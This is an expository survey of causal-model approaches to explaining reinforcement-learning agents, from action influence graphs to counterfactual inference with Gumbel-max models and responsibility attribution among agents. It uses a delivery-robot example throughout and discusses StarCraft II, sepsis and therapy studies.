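To find out whether the water makes the wheels slip or makes the robot brake too late, the engineer needs to know the steps between the water and the crash. A causal model lists the variables and what each depends on, so that someone can follow an action through its effects to the reward. The explanation is then a chain: the robot went the long way, which kept it off the wet floor, which gave its wheels a better grip, which made a crash less likely.

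### Variables, equations and interventions

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes. Variables that have an equation are *endogenous*, and those whose values come from outside the model, such as the weather or chance, are *exogenous*. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph.

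For a trip from the fork, the equations could be:

- steps = 1 on the short route, 3 on the long route
- crash = 1 if u is below 0.2 on the short route or below 0.1 on the long route, and otherwise 0
- arrival = 1 − crash
- reward = 10 × arrival − 30 × crash − steps

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1 that stands for everything the model leaves out.

The equations are causal because they should still hold when somebody interferes. An *intervention* forces a variable to take a certain value and leaves the equations for all other variables unchanged. Past records aren't always enough to predict what an intervention would do. Suppose a manager had let the robot use the short route only on dry days. The records would show few crashes there, but they wouldn't show what happens if someone sends the robot that way on a wet day. The weather is a *confounder*, a common cause of the route and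 the crashes.

The engineer could add variables for wheel grip and braking distance to the model, and then intervene on each. If better tyres prevent the crashes but earlier braking doesn't, the cause is poor grip.

### A graph with actions on its arrows

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapted these models to agents. In its *action influence model*, each arrow is labeled with an action, and a variable has a separate equation for each action that influences it. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent the rewards.

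Their main example is an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, simplified to four actions and nine state variables. The part of the graph that matters here is:

- *build supply depot*: workers → supply depots
- *build barracks*: workers → barracks
- *train marine*: supply depots and barracks → army size
- *attack*: army size → enemy units destroyed and enemy buildings destroyed

A person draws this graph by hand. A program stores the agent's experiences during training and uses them to fit the equations by regression. When the agent builds a supply depot, that experience updates only the equation for that action, which predicts the number of depots from the number of workers.

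To explain an action, the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches the rewards. Madumal and colleagues define three kinds of explanation:

- A *complete explanation* gives every variable on the chain, with its current value.
- A *minimally complete explanation* gives the variable that the action changes, the variables immediately before the rewards, and the rewards. From a single chain of six variables, it would keep the first one and the last two.
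- A *minimally complete contrastive explanation* compares the chain for the agent's action with the chain for the foil and keeps only the values that differ, along with the rewards the agent is pursuing.

The shorter version draws on psychological research that found people consider the goal the most important part of explaining an action. It also includes the first variable because a distant goal alone wouldn't explain why the agent chose this particular action.

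### Why not build barracks?

In one worked example, an agent builds a supply depot and someone asks why it didn't build barracks. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and an army of 22, and it has destroyed ten units and seven buildings. The counterfactual state, in which building barracks would be the better choice, is the same except that it has three supply depots. A template turns this difference into the explanation that building a depot is more desirable because it leads to more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

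The sentence leaves out both numbers, which are the most informative part. It also doesn't explain why the agent prefers depots, since barracks lead to a larger army and more destruction too. The player needs to know that the shortage of depots is limiting the army's growth. A better answer would be "I have one depot and need three before more barracks are worth building."

The figure of three depots is also hard to derive from the definitions. To build the counterfactual state, the program is supposed to keep the current values of the variables the foil depends on and simulate those it would change. Building barracks depends on workers and changes the number of barracks, but in the example the number of barracks stays at two and the number of depots changes. Madumal and colleagues describe three as the optimal number of depots, which suggests that it is a target rather than a consequence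 of building barracks.

### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their models in six tasks by using them to predict the agent's next action. They reasoned that a model too inaccurate to do this would be no use to a person. For each equation, the program predicts the variable's next value and compares it with the current one. It then picks the action whose equation predicts the largest change, on the assumption that the agent will do whatever has the most impact.

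With linear regression, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% of the time in BipedalWalker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the model can't handle accurately. In the other four tasks, accuracy was between 68.2% and 83.8%. Replacing linear regression with neural networks usually helped little or not at all.

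These scores are hard to judge without a baseline. The 83.8% comes from CartPole, a pole-balancing task with two actions, where random guessing would be right half the time. An agent that attacks on most turns would also be easy to predict without a causal model, and Madumal and colleagues don't report how often the agent chose its most common action.

The prediction rule also doesn't take the agent's reward function into account. At the fork, the largest change is the three steps of the long route, so the rule predicts that the robot will take that route. This is correct when the penalty is 1 per step. When the penalty is 3, the robot takes the short route, but the rule still predicts the long one because the equations for steps, crashes and arrivals haven't changed.

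### A good reason that may not be the agent's reason

The failed prediction illustrates the main objection to these explanations, which is that the graph describes the environment and the agent may contain nothing like it. Madumal and colleagues designed their method for *model-free* agents, which learn what to do without learning an explicit model of how the environment works. The robot at the fork just compares its two action values and has no variable for grip or water.

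A causal chain can therefore show that an action was sensible without showing why the agent took it. The long route leads to fewer crashes even if the robot chose it by tossing a coin. The short route takes fewer steps, so a program could produce an equally sound chain for either choice. This is most harmful to an engineer looking for faults, because a plausible justification can hide that the agent was responding to the lighting.

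Madumal and colleagues defend their method by arguing that an approximate model can be good enough to explain particular decisions. Learning a full model of the environment is difficult, they say, but fitting rough equations to a given graph may be feasible. People can specify the direction of cause and effect much more easily than its size, and can check their assumptions against data. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the equations are inaccurate, but not to the objection about the agent's reasons, which would apply even if every equation were perfect.

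Agents that adapt well to changes in their environment must, in a sense, have causal knowledge. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt that holds under certain regularity assumptions. If an agent's result after every local change to its environment is within δ of the best possible, its behaviour determines an approximate causal model of whatever affects its reward. The model's error falls to zero as δ does, so the behaviour of an agent that always adapts perfectly determines the relevant causal graph exactly.

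The theorem supports causal explanations for very adaptable agents, but not for a robot trained in one building that would keep avoiding the short corridor after the floor had dried. Some model-free agents develop internal plans, but researchers have to show this for each agent. The theorem also concerns a model that someone could extract from the agent's choices, and that model may differ from the graph an expert drew.

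### Actions that make later actions possible

Madumal and colleagues accepted a version of the objection in their follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They wrote that the structural equations model the environment and not the policy, so the explanations give reasons why an action would be a good idea. The new method adds a model that imitates the policy, and its explanations include the *distal action*, a later action that the present one makes possible.

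The idea came partly from 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents that 30 people wrote in their own words. Future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of its situation. Psychologists call such patterns *opportunity chains*, in which A enables B and B causes C. For example, a storm leaves water that freezes, which enables someone to slip and have an accident. However, people may have been more likely to mention the future because they had to predict the agent's next action on the same page.

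Earlier chains already depended on later actions without mentioning them. Building a supply depot destroys nothing unless the agent goes on to train marines and attack. The new method makes this explicit by combining three parts:

- A small decision tree learns to imitate the agent's choices. The conditions on the path to an action, such as "the army is smaller than this", serve as the reasons for it.
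- The action influence graph supplies the goal and removes any conditions that are not on the action's causal chain.
- A recurrent neural network, which works on sequences, predicts the distal action from the states and actions so far.

When the agent trains a marine, the older method explains that this leads to a larger army and so to more destruction. The newer method adds that the army is below its optimal size of 18 and that training a marine enables an attack. A player can use the newer explanation to anticipate what the agent will do.

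The tree also predicts the agent's actions better than the equations did.

| Task | Linear equations | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| CartPole | 83.8% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Lunar Lander | 68.4% | 72.8% |
| Taxi | 68.2% | 82.4% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree has only as many endpoints as there are actions, so its rules are short enough to read. Removing this limit made little difference in most tasks but lowered the StarCraft II score to 86.0%. The scores measure only the tree, not the network that predicts the distal action.

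This partly answers the objection, because a tree trained on the robot's trips would change if the robot's policy changed. But in Lunar Lander, the tree predicts a different action from the agent's more than a quarter of the time, and its explanation is then for an action the agent didn't take. Even a tree that matched every action could rely on different features than the agent does.

Removing conditions that are off the causal chain can also hide flaws in the agent's policy. Suppose the robot avoids the short corridor because of its lighting, and the tree correctly picks this up. Lighting doesn't cause crashes, so the method would remove it and leave only reasons that sound sensible. The explanation would be easier to accept, but it would omit the evidence an engineer most needs, which is that the robot's choice depends on lighting.

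### Learning the graph

Drawing the graph by hand requires an expert, who can be wrong. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead learn the graph from the agent's experience. Someone still has to divide the state into meaningful variables, but the program infers which variables influence which.

The program uses a *conditional independence test* to decide which arrows to draw from current variables to variables at the next step. It draws an arrow only if knowing the current variable still helps to predict the later one once all the other current variables are known. For example, if poor lighting and wet floors usually occur together, lighting alone would seem to predict slipping. Lighting would stop helping once the program took the water into account, so the program would draw no arrow from lighting to slipping.

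The program then trains a small neural network for each variable to predict its next value from its causes. These networks assign each cause a weight that depends on the action. To get the graph for a given action, the program removes causes whose weight is below a threshold. Because the action is an input to the networks, the method doesn't need a separate equation for each action and can handle continuous actions.

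To explain an action, the program simulates the most probable future, links the graphs for successive steps and highlights every path from the current state to the rewards. In Lunar Lander, the thrust first changed the craft's speed and rotation, which in turn changed its angle and its distance from the target. For the robot at the fork, the most probable future would again contain no crash.

Yu and colleagues checked the learned graphs in an artificial task with many misleading correlations. Their method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly, compared with 97.0% when learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% when using the weights without the independence tests.

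A learned graph can contain only what the agent's experience reveals. In a StarCraft II task where the goal was to build marines, the program correctly found that barracks require a supply depot and that marines come from barracks. It missed that more workers bring in more money, because the agent had rarely tried building extra workers. The Lunar Lander graph showed no cause for the craft coming to rest. Yu and colleagues concluded that resting was not an important consideration for the agent, but a lack of suitable data would produce the same gap.

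The missing link between workers and money may still be informative, because Yu and colleagues used the same causal model to train that agent. The agent practised on experiences the model simulated, so an error in the model could also become an error in the agent's policy. The blackjack agents of Yau and colleagues similarly learned from an unrepresentative set of hands. In three of the four tasks where Yu and colleagues tried this training method, agents learned faster or scored higher than agents trained without a model, and did almost as well as agents trained with less readable models.

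Shared training brings the explanation closer to the agent's reasons, but the two can still differ because the finished policy is a separate neural network that doesn't use the graph when it acts. The Lunar Lander example lacks even this advantage because the researchers fitted the causal model to an agent they had already trained.

Learning the graph therefore removes the need for an expert to draw its arrows and can correct an expert's mistakes, but even a perfectly learned graph would still describe the corridors.

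More recent methods build similar models for other purposes. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) describes a forward model that treats an action as an intervention. The action sets some variables directly and affects the others only through the learned graph, from the next step on. *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* learns a structural causal model of a simulated mobile phone network and uses it to generate counterfactual explanations. In *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023) do not assume a graph. They sample alternative futures from a predictive model and rank the causes that stand out, which suits settings such as traffic, where several agents affect each other.

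### From single actions to strategy

Putting actions on the arrows works less well when one player controls many units at once. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) point out that attacking units can only attack, so an arrow from them to the enemy's base would always be present when they attack it. The arrow would show only what anyone watching the game can already see.

Their method, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, drops the actions and looks for links between strategic quantities. In MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research, these are the numbers of each type of unit on both sides. Experts choose the quantities, and the program finds the links as follows:

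1. It replays games by the trained agent and records the quantities whenever they change.
2. For each ordered pair, it trains a statistical model to predict the change in one quantity from the current value of the other. The model also takes the remaining quantities into account, so that they don't act as confounders.
3. It estimates how the prediction would differ if the possible cause were higher and everything else were the same.
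4. It draws an arrow if the middle 95% of these estimates are all above zero or all below it.

The method produces a global graph for the agent's play as a whole and local graphs for particular moments. One local graph linked the agent's barracks to more Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, and those units to fewer of the enemy's strong Heavy units. The agent then built a Ranged unit, which destroyed an enemy Heavy.

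To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues predicted the agent's action from its direct causes in the local graph. They compared the results with those of a linear model and a decision tree that could use every feature of the state.

| Task | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
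| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did best on every task except the simplest. It built the MicroRTS-Lite graph in 0.5 seconds, while two methods that use conditional independence tests took 7.4 and 20.9 seconds.

The comparison includes only situations in which the graph contained a cause for the action, so it leaves out those the method couldn't explain. The tested graphs also included the agent's action as a variable, while the strategic graph consists only of unit counts, so high scores for the tested graphs don't establish that the strategic graph is accurate.

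The strategic graph also depends on the 95% threshold. Raising the threshold from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including one from the enemy's barracks to its Heavy units and one from the agent's base to its workers. Both arrows reflect real causes in the game, since only barracks produce Heavy units and only bases produce workers. At 99%, the graph also lost the two arrows showing that the agent trades off Heavy units against Ranged ones. A missing arrow is therefore poor evidence that two things are unrelated.

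The main objection to the graphs is that they do not record the agent's internal reasoning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour. The graphs also depend on how the opponent plays. The opponent in the MicroRTS experiments was a fixed program, so a link leading to fewer enemy units may not hold against an opponent that plays differently.

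### Intervening on the agent

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random change to every action the agent takes and observe how the total reward responds, instead of relying on records of its normal behaviour. Because the changes are random, no confounder can affect both the changes and the reward.

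Their program summarises each episode in one number, Z, and fits a simple model in which the total reward is a multiple of Z plus noise. Z is a weighted sum of the agent's states and actions at each time, so the weights show which behaviour goes with success. The program learns Z so that the simple model responds to the random changes in nearly the same way as the full system.

The weights showed that an agent trained to swing a pendulum upright did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. In simulated table tennis, a robot arm scored well when it swung back before the ball arrived and poorly when it swung forward too early. A causal graph of the pendulum or the ball would not contain these faults, because they are in the policy. But they are patterns over many episodes and don't explain why the agent took a particular action.

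In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) answer the main objection more directly for single actions. They build a causal model of the calculation that produces the policy. Its variables include the rewards, transition probabilities and state values, and its final variable is the chosen action. A cause in this model is therefore something that actually affected the decision.

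The robot's calculation is small enough to show how this works. Let a be the reward for arriving, c the penalty for a crash and t the penalty for each step. The long route's advantage over the short one is

0.1a + 0.1c − 2t

which is 1 + 3 − 2 = 2 with the usual numbers. Reducing c below 10 would reverse the choice, as would raising t above 2, so each is a cause on its own. Changing a is not enough, unless the designer punishes the robot for arriving. But if t were 1.8, the robot would still go the long way by a margin of 0.4, and reducing a to 0 would then reverse the choice.

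Nashed and colleagues measure this difference with a *responsibility* score:

ρ = 1 / (1 + |W|)

Here |W| is the number of other variables that have to change before the possible cause makes a difference. The crash and step penalties each score 1, and the reward for arriving scores ½. If the designer changes the step penalty to 3, the calculation changes too, so the explanation won't justify a route the robot no longer takes.

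This works best for agents that plan with an explicit model, because their rewards and probabilities can be changed directly. A neural network trained without a model usually has no separate number for the chance of a crash. Nashed and colleagues have approximate methods for such networks, but these mostly have to vary the network's inputs, which makes the result more like a perception explanation.

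## Working out what the action changed

After a trip, people ask what the robot's choice of route changed, rather than why the robot chose it. Someone who has received a parcel wonders whether the long route helped. If the parcel is broken, its owner wants to know whether the short route would have saved it.

The robot's own forecast helps to explain its choice, but it is one number that is easily mistaken for a measure of what the choice achieved. If the robot had wrongly learned that it arrives 95% of the time by the long route and 70% by the short one, it expected the long route to add 0.25 to its chance of arrival, but the actual effect could be different.

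The average effect over many trips is closer to what the action changed. The true probability of arrival is 0.9 by the long route and 0.8 by the other, so taking the long route raises it by 0.1. An engineer can measure this effect by choosing the robot's route at random on each trip and comparing the arrival rates.

But the customer is asking about one trip. An average effect of 0.1 could mean that the long route prevents failure on one trip in ten and never causes it, or that it prevents failure on two trips in ten and causes it on one. The difference matters a great deal to a customer whose parcel has just been crushed.

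### What one trip can show

Suppose we could see how each of 100 trips would turn out by both routes. The long route succeeds on 90 trips, and the short route fails on 20. The important number is how many of the 20 trips that fail by the short route would succeed by the long one.

If any luck that makes the short route succeed also makes the long one succeed, the long route fails only on trips where the short one would fail too. Those trips account for 10 of the short route's 20 failures. The other 10 fall among the long route's 90 successes, so 10 of those 90 trips, or 0.11, would have failed by the short route. If luck on the two routes is independent, the figure is 18 of 90, or 0.20. It is at most 20 of 90, or 0.22, which happens when all the short route's failures fall among the long route's successes.

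| How the routes' luck is related | Robot arrived: chance the short route would have failed | Robot crashed: chance the short route would have succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Luck that saves the short route also saves the long one | 0.11 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| The routes never fail together | 0.22 | 1 |

The three answers are fairly close after an arrival, and according to all of them the parcel would probably have arrived anyway. After a crash, they range from impossible to certain. The robot's record is therefore least useful for explaining crashes, even though people are more likely to demand an explanation for them.

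More trips would make the values 0.9 and 0.8 more precise, but each trip uses only one route, so no record contains both results. Working out what the choice of route changed on a given trip therefore requires an assumption about chance.

The structural equations for the fork already contained such an assumption, because they used the same random number u for both routes, which produces the first row of the table. Drawing a separate number for each route produces the second row, and letting the long route fail when u is above 0.9 instead of below 0.1 produces the third. All three versions have the same crash rates.

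Once the equations are chosen, the calculation finds the values of u that fit what happened, changes the action, and runs the equations again with those values. If the robot arrived by the long route, u was at least 0.1, and the short route would have failed if u was between 0.1 and 0.2. A fresh rollout of the short route draws new random values instead of using the ones that fit what happened, so it always gives the answer that holds when the routes' outcomes are independent.

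### An assumption about chance

When there are two outcomes, epidemiologists often assume monotonicity (the first row), which means that the better treatment never harms anyone who would have done well on the worse one. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for an equivalent for more than two outcomes.

They show why one is needed with an example in which an action leads to outcomes 1 to 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and outcome 2 occurs. For an alternative action, the probabilities are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A program could simulate either action by giving each outcome a stretch of the line from 0 to 1 as long as its probability, then picking a random point. If the stretches are in numerical order, any point that gives outcome 2 for the original action gives outcome 3 for the alternative. If the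 last two stretches are swapped, the same point gives outcome 4 for the alternative. The first result is strange because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before.

Their condition, *counterfactual stability*, rules this out. Let p be the probabilities under the action taken and p′ those under the alternative, and suppose outcome i occurred. Then outcome j could not have occurred instead if

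p′ᵢ / pᵢ ≥ p′ⱼ / pⱼ

The result can change only to an outcome whose probability has risen relative to the observed outcome's. With two outcomes, this condition implies monotonicity, so at the fork it gives 0.11 after an arrival and 0 after a crash.

To compute counterfactuals, Oberst and Sontag use a *Gumbel-max* model, which satisfies the condition:

outcome = the j with the highest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ

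Each gⱼ is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, so the outcomes occur with exactly the probabilities p. The program samples sets of g that would have produced the observed outcome, replaces p with p′ and checks which outcome now comes first. This works for any model with a finite number of states. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data can't distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities.

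The researchers used the method to look for faults in a treatment policy for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They simulated records for 1,000 patients under a good policy that occasionally took a random action. They then hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, fitted a model to the remaining data, and trained a new policy on that model. The new policy was bad, as they intended. Yet two standard ways of estimating its performance from the records rated it above the original, and the average over counterfactual episodes overestimated its performance just as much.

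The individual episodes were more useful. For about 10% of the patients, the record ended in death but the model predicted that the new policy would most likely have led to discharge. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model couldn't take glucose into account, so it predicted a quick recovery.

The counterfactual was therefore false, but it was useful because it showed a doctor where to look. This is a sensible use of the method, though it requires a reviewer who has information the model lacks. A hospital manager who read the same output without the charts might conclude that the new policy would have saved that patient's life.

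### The smallest change that would have helped

Oberst and Sontag replace the whole policy, but people who want an explanation usually want to know which few decisions to change. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) searches for the best sequence of actions that differs from the recorded one in at most k places.

Their program works backwards from the end of the episode. Let h(s,r,c) be the highest expected reward over the last r steps, starting in state s with c changes left. At each step there are two options:

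- repeat the recorded action, which gives R + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r−1, c)
- take another action, which gives R + Σ P(s′) h(s′, r−1, c−1)

R is the reward for the step, and P is the counterfactual probability of each next state s′. The program gets P from a Gumbel-max model of what happened at that point in the record. The program keeps the better option. Because the next state is uncertain, the result is a rule for choosing actions, and the changes may differ depending on how the imagined episode unfolds.

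In artificial tasks with 20 states and 10 actions, the altered sequences always had a better expected outcome than the recorded ones. This is partly by design, since the program can repeat the recorded sequence and so can't do worse. Noisier tasks offered larger relative improvements but also many more distinct explanations, so a person would soon have too many to read.

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used records from 73 people who received cognitive behavioural therapy for depression in a clinical trial. Each had between 10 and 20 weekly sessions. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 session themes. Changing the themes of up to three sessions improved the expected outcome by more than 3% for only a fifth of the patients. One patient's expected outcome improved by 9.5%, mainly through replacing sessions on restructuring thoughts with sessions on becoming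 more active, starting when the depression began to worsen. A clinical psychologist who had worked on the trial found this sensible, because restructuring thoughts is very hard for someone with severe symptoms.

Tsirtsis and colleagues think the small improvements suggest that most therapists had chosen almost the best themes. It is equally plausible that the theme doesn't matter much, or that five levels of severity are too coarse to show that it does. Therapists also choose themes for reasons missing from the records, which could confound the estimated probabilities. The program couldn't suggest a theme that had never been used at a given level of severity, which is a reasonable precaution but limits how much improvement it can find. The researchers call for more data, other causal models and a study with therapists.

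Any explanation of this kind also risks judging actions with hindsight. The program infers the luck of the recorded episode and uses it to choose better actions, which the therapist could not do. Similarly, if the routes at the fork are independent and the robot has just crashed on the long one, the short route would have worked with probability 0.8, but the robot still made the right choice.

### Objections to Gumbel-max

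Counterfactual stability can permit results that it seems designed to exclude. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes an illness with three outcomes. The probabilities of "bad", "better" and "best" are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. If an untreated patient's outcome is "better", stability allows that treatment would have made it "bad", because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. Doctors would reject this result if they knew that the treatment never harms anyone.

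Haugh and Singal compute the lowest and highest answers that any model consistent with the probabilities could give, instead of choosing one model. In their example, a woman dies of breast cancer after her insurer refuses to pay for screening, and they ask how likely it is that she would have lived if it had paid. In one constructed case, where nobody diagnosed the cancer before she died, the probability was always above 0.85, and the range was at most about 10 percentage points wide. Adding stability narrowed the range to about 5 points, and assuming that better care never worsens the outcome narrowed it to about 1.

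In another case, doctors found the cancer and began treatment shortly before she died. Death so soon after treatment is rare in the model, which suggests an aggressive cancer that earlier screening might not have stopped. The lower limit was close to zero, and without further assumptions the range was wide. As at the fork, the precision of the method's answer varies greatly between episodes. Oberst and Sontag had left open whether Gumbel-max is the only model that satisfies stability. The calculations showed that it isn't, because the upper and lower limits still differed under stability.

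A more awkward problem is that the Gumbel-max answer depends on how the states are named. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the recorded action and the alternative have no possible next state in common, the recorded outcome has no effect on the answer, which is the same as for a fresh run.

Suppose the engineer labels the robot's outcomes "arrived" and "crashed". After a crash on the long route, Gumbel-max gives the short route no chance of success. If the engineer instead records where the crash happened, so that "crashed in the long corridor" and "crashed in the short corridor" are different states, and does the same for arrivals, the short route's chance of success rises to 0.80, even though nothing in the building has changed.

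Kazemi and colleagues respond by keeping the imagined episode close to the recorded one. The strictest version requires the two to share a possible next state at every step, while looser versions require this at least once within a given number of steps. In a small grid where the recorded agent had fallen into a dangerous square, no allowed path did any better until that number reached seven, when the agent could reach the goal. This constraint prevents the program from presenting a fresh run as a counterfactual. It doesn't show that the program carries over the right luck, because two next states having the same name is weak evidence that they have the same cause.

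Researchers have also proposed choosing the model that makes estimates of counterfactual effects vary as little as possible. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021) train a family of models to do this in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*. At the fork, the effect varies least from trip to trip when both routes share the same luck, so this standard would favour 0.11. But an estimate that varies little can still be wrong, and the customer has no reason to prefer it.

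Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, compute limits as Haugh and Singal do, but use formulas instead of a long search. For outcomes with different names, the formulas give exactly 0.11 and 0.22 after the robot's arrival. When the outcomes share names, two assumptions apply. One is stability, and the other is that an outcome that could have happened but didn't can't become more likely than it originally was. Together, these assumptions lower the upper limit to 0.20.

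In five simulated tasks, Lally and colleagues compared actions chosen by their worst result within the limits with actions chosen using Gumbel-max. The worst-case method had better worst-case results in every task and ran 4 to 251 times faster. The better results are almost guaranteed, since only this method aims at the worst case, but they still show how much can depend on the model. In the sepsis task, the average worst-case value was 1,660 for the worst-case method and −85 for Gumbel-max.

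They also tested whether both methods could predict a policy's average reward from another policy's episodes, and both could. That test doesn't measure how accurate a method is on single episodes. All three rows of the robot's table have the same average effect of 0.1, so a method can pass with any of them.

Avoiding an assumption makes the answer less definite. In the noisiest of the tasks, the limits on a probability were 0.55 apart on average. Even so, unless somebody knows more about the crash, we can truthfully tell the owner of the broken parcel only that the probability is between 0 and 1.

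### Slips, doors and jammed wheels

The models so far treat events such as a slipping wheel or a stranger opening a door as part of chance, but often someone knows that they happened. If the robot logs these events, an engineer can give each one its own variable.

Suppose that a wheel jams on 5% of trips, which causes a crash on either route, and that all other hazards are independent. The overall crash rates are still 10% on the long route and 20% on the short one, so jams cause half of the crashes on the long route. After a crash on the long route, the chance that the short route would have succeeded is 0.42 without the log. With the log, that chance is 0 if a jam was recorded and 0.84 if not.

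An engineer building a counterfactual has to decide whether each event in it would have happened anyway. The robot's wheel would have jammed on either route, so the jam stays in the counterfactual. A passer-by who opened a door because they heard the robot coming would have left it shut if the robot had gone the other way. The robot's choice caused the door to be opened, so that event shouldn't be held fixed. It is better to model the passer-by as another agent with their own policy.

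### Dividing an effect among several agents

When several agents act, asking whether any one action changed the outcome can make it seem that no one caused it. Suppose two porters each leave a box in the corridor, and either box is enough to make the robot crash. The robot would still crash if one box were removed, so neither porter seems to have caused the crash.

Theories of *actual causation* deal with this by using a smallest set of actions that would have changed the outcome if they had all been different. Here the set contains both porters' actions. The responsibility score that Nashed and colleagues use for parts of a calculation would give each porter ½, because changing that porter's action makes a difference only if one other action changes too.

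*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022), by Triantafyllou and colleagues, takes this approach to teams in which each agent has only partial information. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) addresses the amount of computation this requires. Both use Gumbel-max models for the agents' choices as well as for the environment, so a different assumption about chance could shift the blame from one agent to another.

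An early action can also affect the outcome by changing what other agents do later. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines the part of an action's effect that passes through a chosen group of agents, and reports that other agents' behaviour often accounts for much of the total effect. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends this to account for the whole effect.

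Their example is a simulated sepsis patient treated by a clinician with an AI assistant. The treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. That is the total effect of the change, and it has two parts:

- The effect through the agents is the change in outcome if the clinician and the assistant had later acted as they would have after the override, but the override had not directly affected the patient. It is about 0.37.
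- The effect through the patient's state is what would then be added by letting the override affect the patient as well. It is about 0.45.

Triantafyllou and colleagues then divide the first part between the clinician and the assistant by *Shapley value*, which is what each adds to the effect, averaged over every order in which they could be included. They divide the second part among the patient's successive states by how much knowing the luck at each state would reduce uncertainty about the effect.

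The percentages, 46% for the agents and 54% for the patient's state, depend on the order of the calculation as well as on the case. Suppose the robot took the short route and crashed. On the long route, a porter would have seen the robot coming and unlocked a door, and the robot would have delivered the parcel. If we calculate the effect through the agents first, the porter unlocks the door but the robot still takes the short route and crashes. That effect is therefore zero, and the formula assigns all the credit to the route. If we start with the route instead, the robot goes the long way but the door stays locked, so the parcel still doesn't arrive. The effect through the route is then zero, and all the credit goes to the porter.

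Both were necessary, so no split between them is uniquely correct. Triantafyllou and colleagues recognize that the two effects, each measured from what actually happened, need not add up to the total, so they designed a formula whose parts do. Anyone using it to assign blame should still calculate it in both orders. The method also needs its own assumption about chance, a form of monotonicity, to give a single answer.

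### Finding the steps that decided an episode

An agent may take hundreds of actions in an episode, so an engineer investigating a failure needs to know which ones to examine first. EDGE, a method that Guo and colleagues published in 2021, trains a separate model to predict the final reward of finished episodes from their states and actions. The model's prediction is a weighted sum over time steps, so the weights indicate which steps matter most. Guo and colleagues used these steps to find weaknesses in agents and correct some of the agents' errors.

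This method needs only recorded episodes, but a step can predict the outcome without having changed it. For example, hitting the wall perfectly predicts a failed delivery, but by then the robot has no choice left to make. The engineer needs to examine the robot's earlier choice at the fork.

The history explanations of Saulières, Cooper and Bannay score each action in a recorded episode. The user names a condition that holds at the end of the episode, such as "the parcel has arrived". For each action, the program calculates the probability of reaching that condition if the agent takes the action and then follows its policy, and subtracts the average probability for the other available actions. At the fork, the long route scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

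The score measures the action's average effect in that state, rather than its effect in the recorded episode. If the log showed that the short corridor had been blocked all morning, the score would not change unless the state included the blockage. The score is still a good way to find important decisions, and it needs no assumption about how chance events on one route relate to those on the other. For long episodes, where the exact calculation takes too much computation, a later version works backwards from an important action near the end and looks for the earlier action that made that situation likely.

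Both methods rank steps one at a time and could miss two actions that mattered only together, like the porters' boxes. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) looks for the smallest number of changed actions that would have brought the expected reward up to a chosen level. The improvement has to hold for every causal model that the paper's limits allow and for every set of transition probabilities that reasonably fits the data, because in practice those probabilities are estimates. The method can also run in reverse to find the actions responsible for a success.

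In one recorded episode, an agent crossing a grid walked into a fire. When allowed to change one action, the program changed the second, sending the agent back towards the start. Most of the imagined episodes then avoided the fire, but none reached the goal. When allowed two changes, the program changed the action that had led into the fire, and more than 60% of the imagined episodes reached the goal. Which action was decisive therefore depends on whether the user asks why the agent burned or why it didn't reach the goal.

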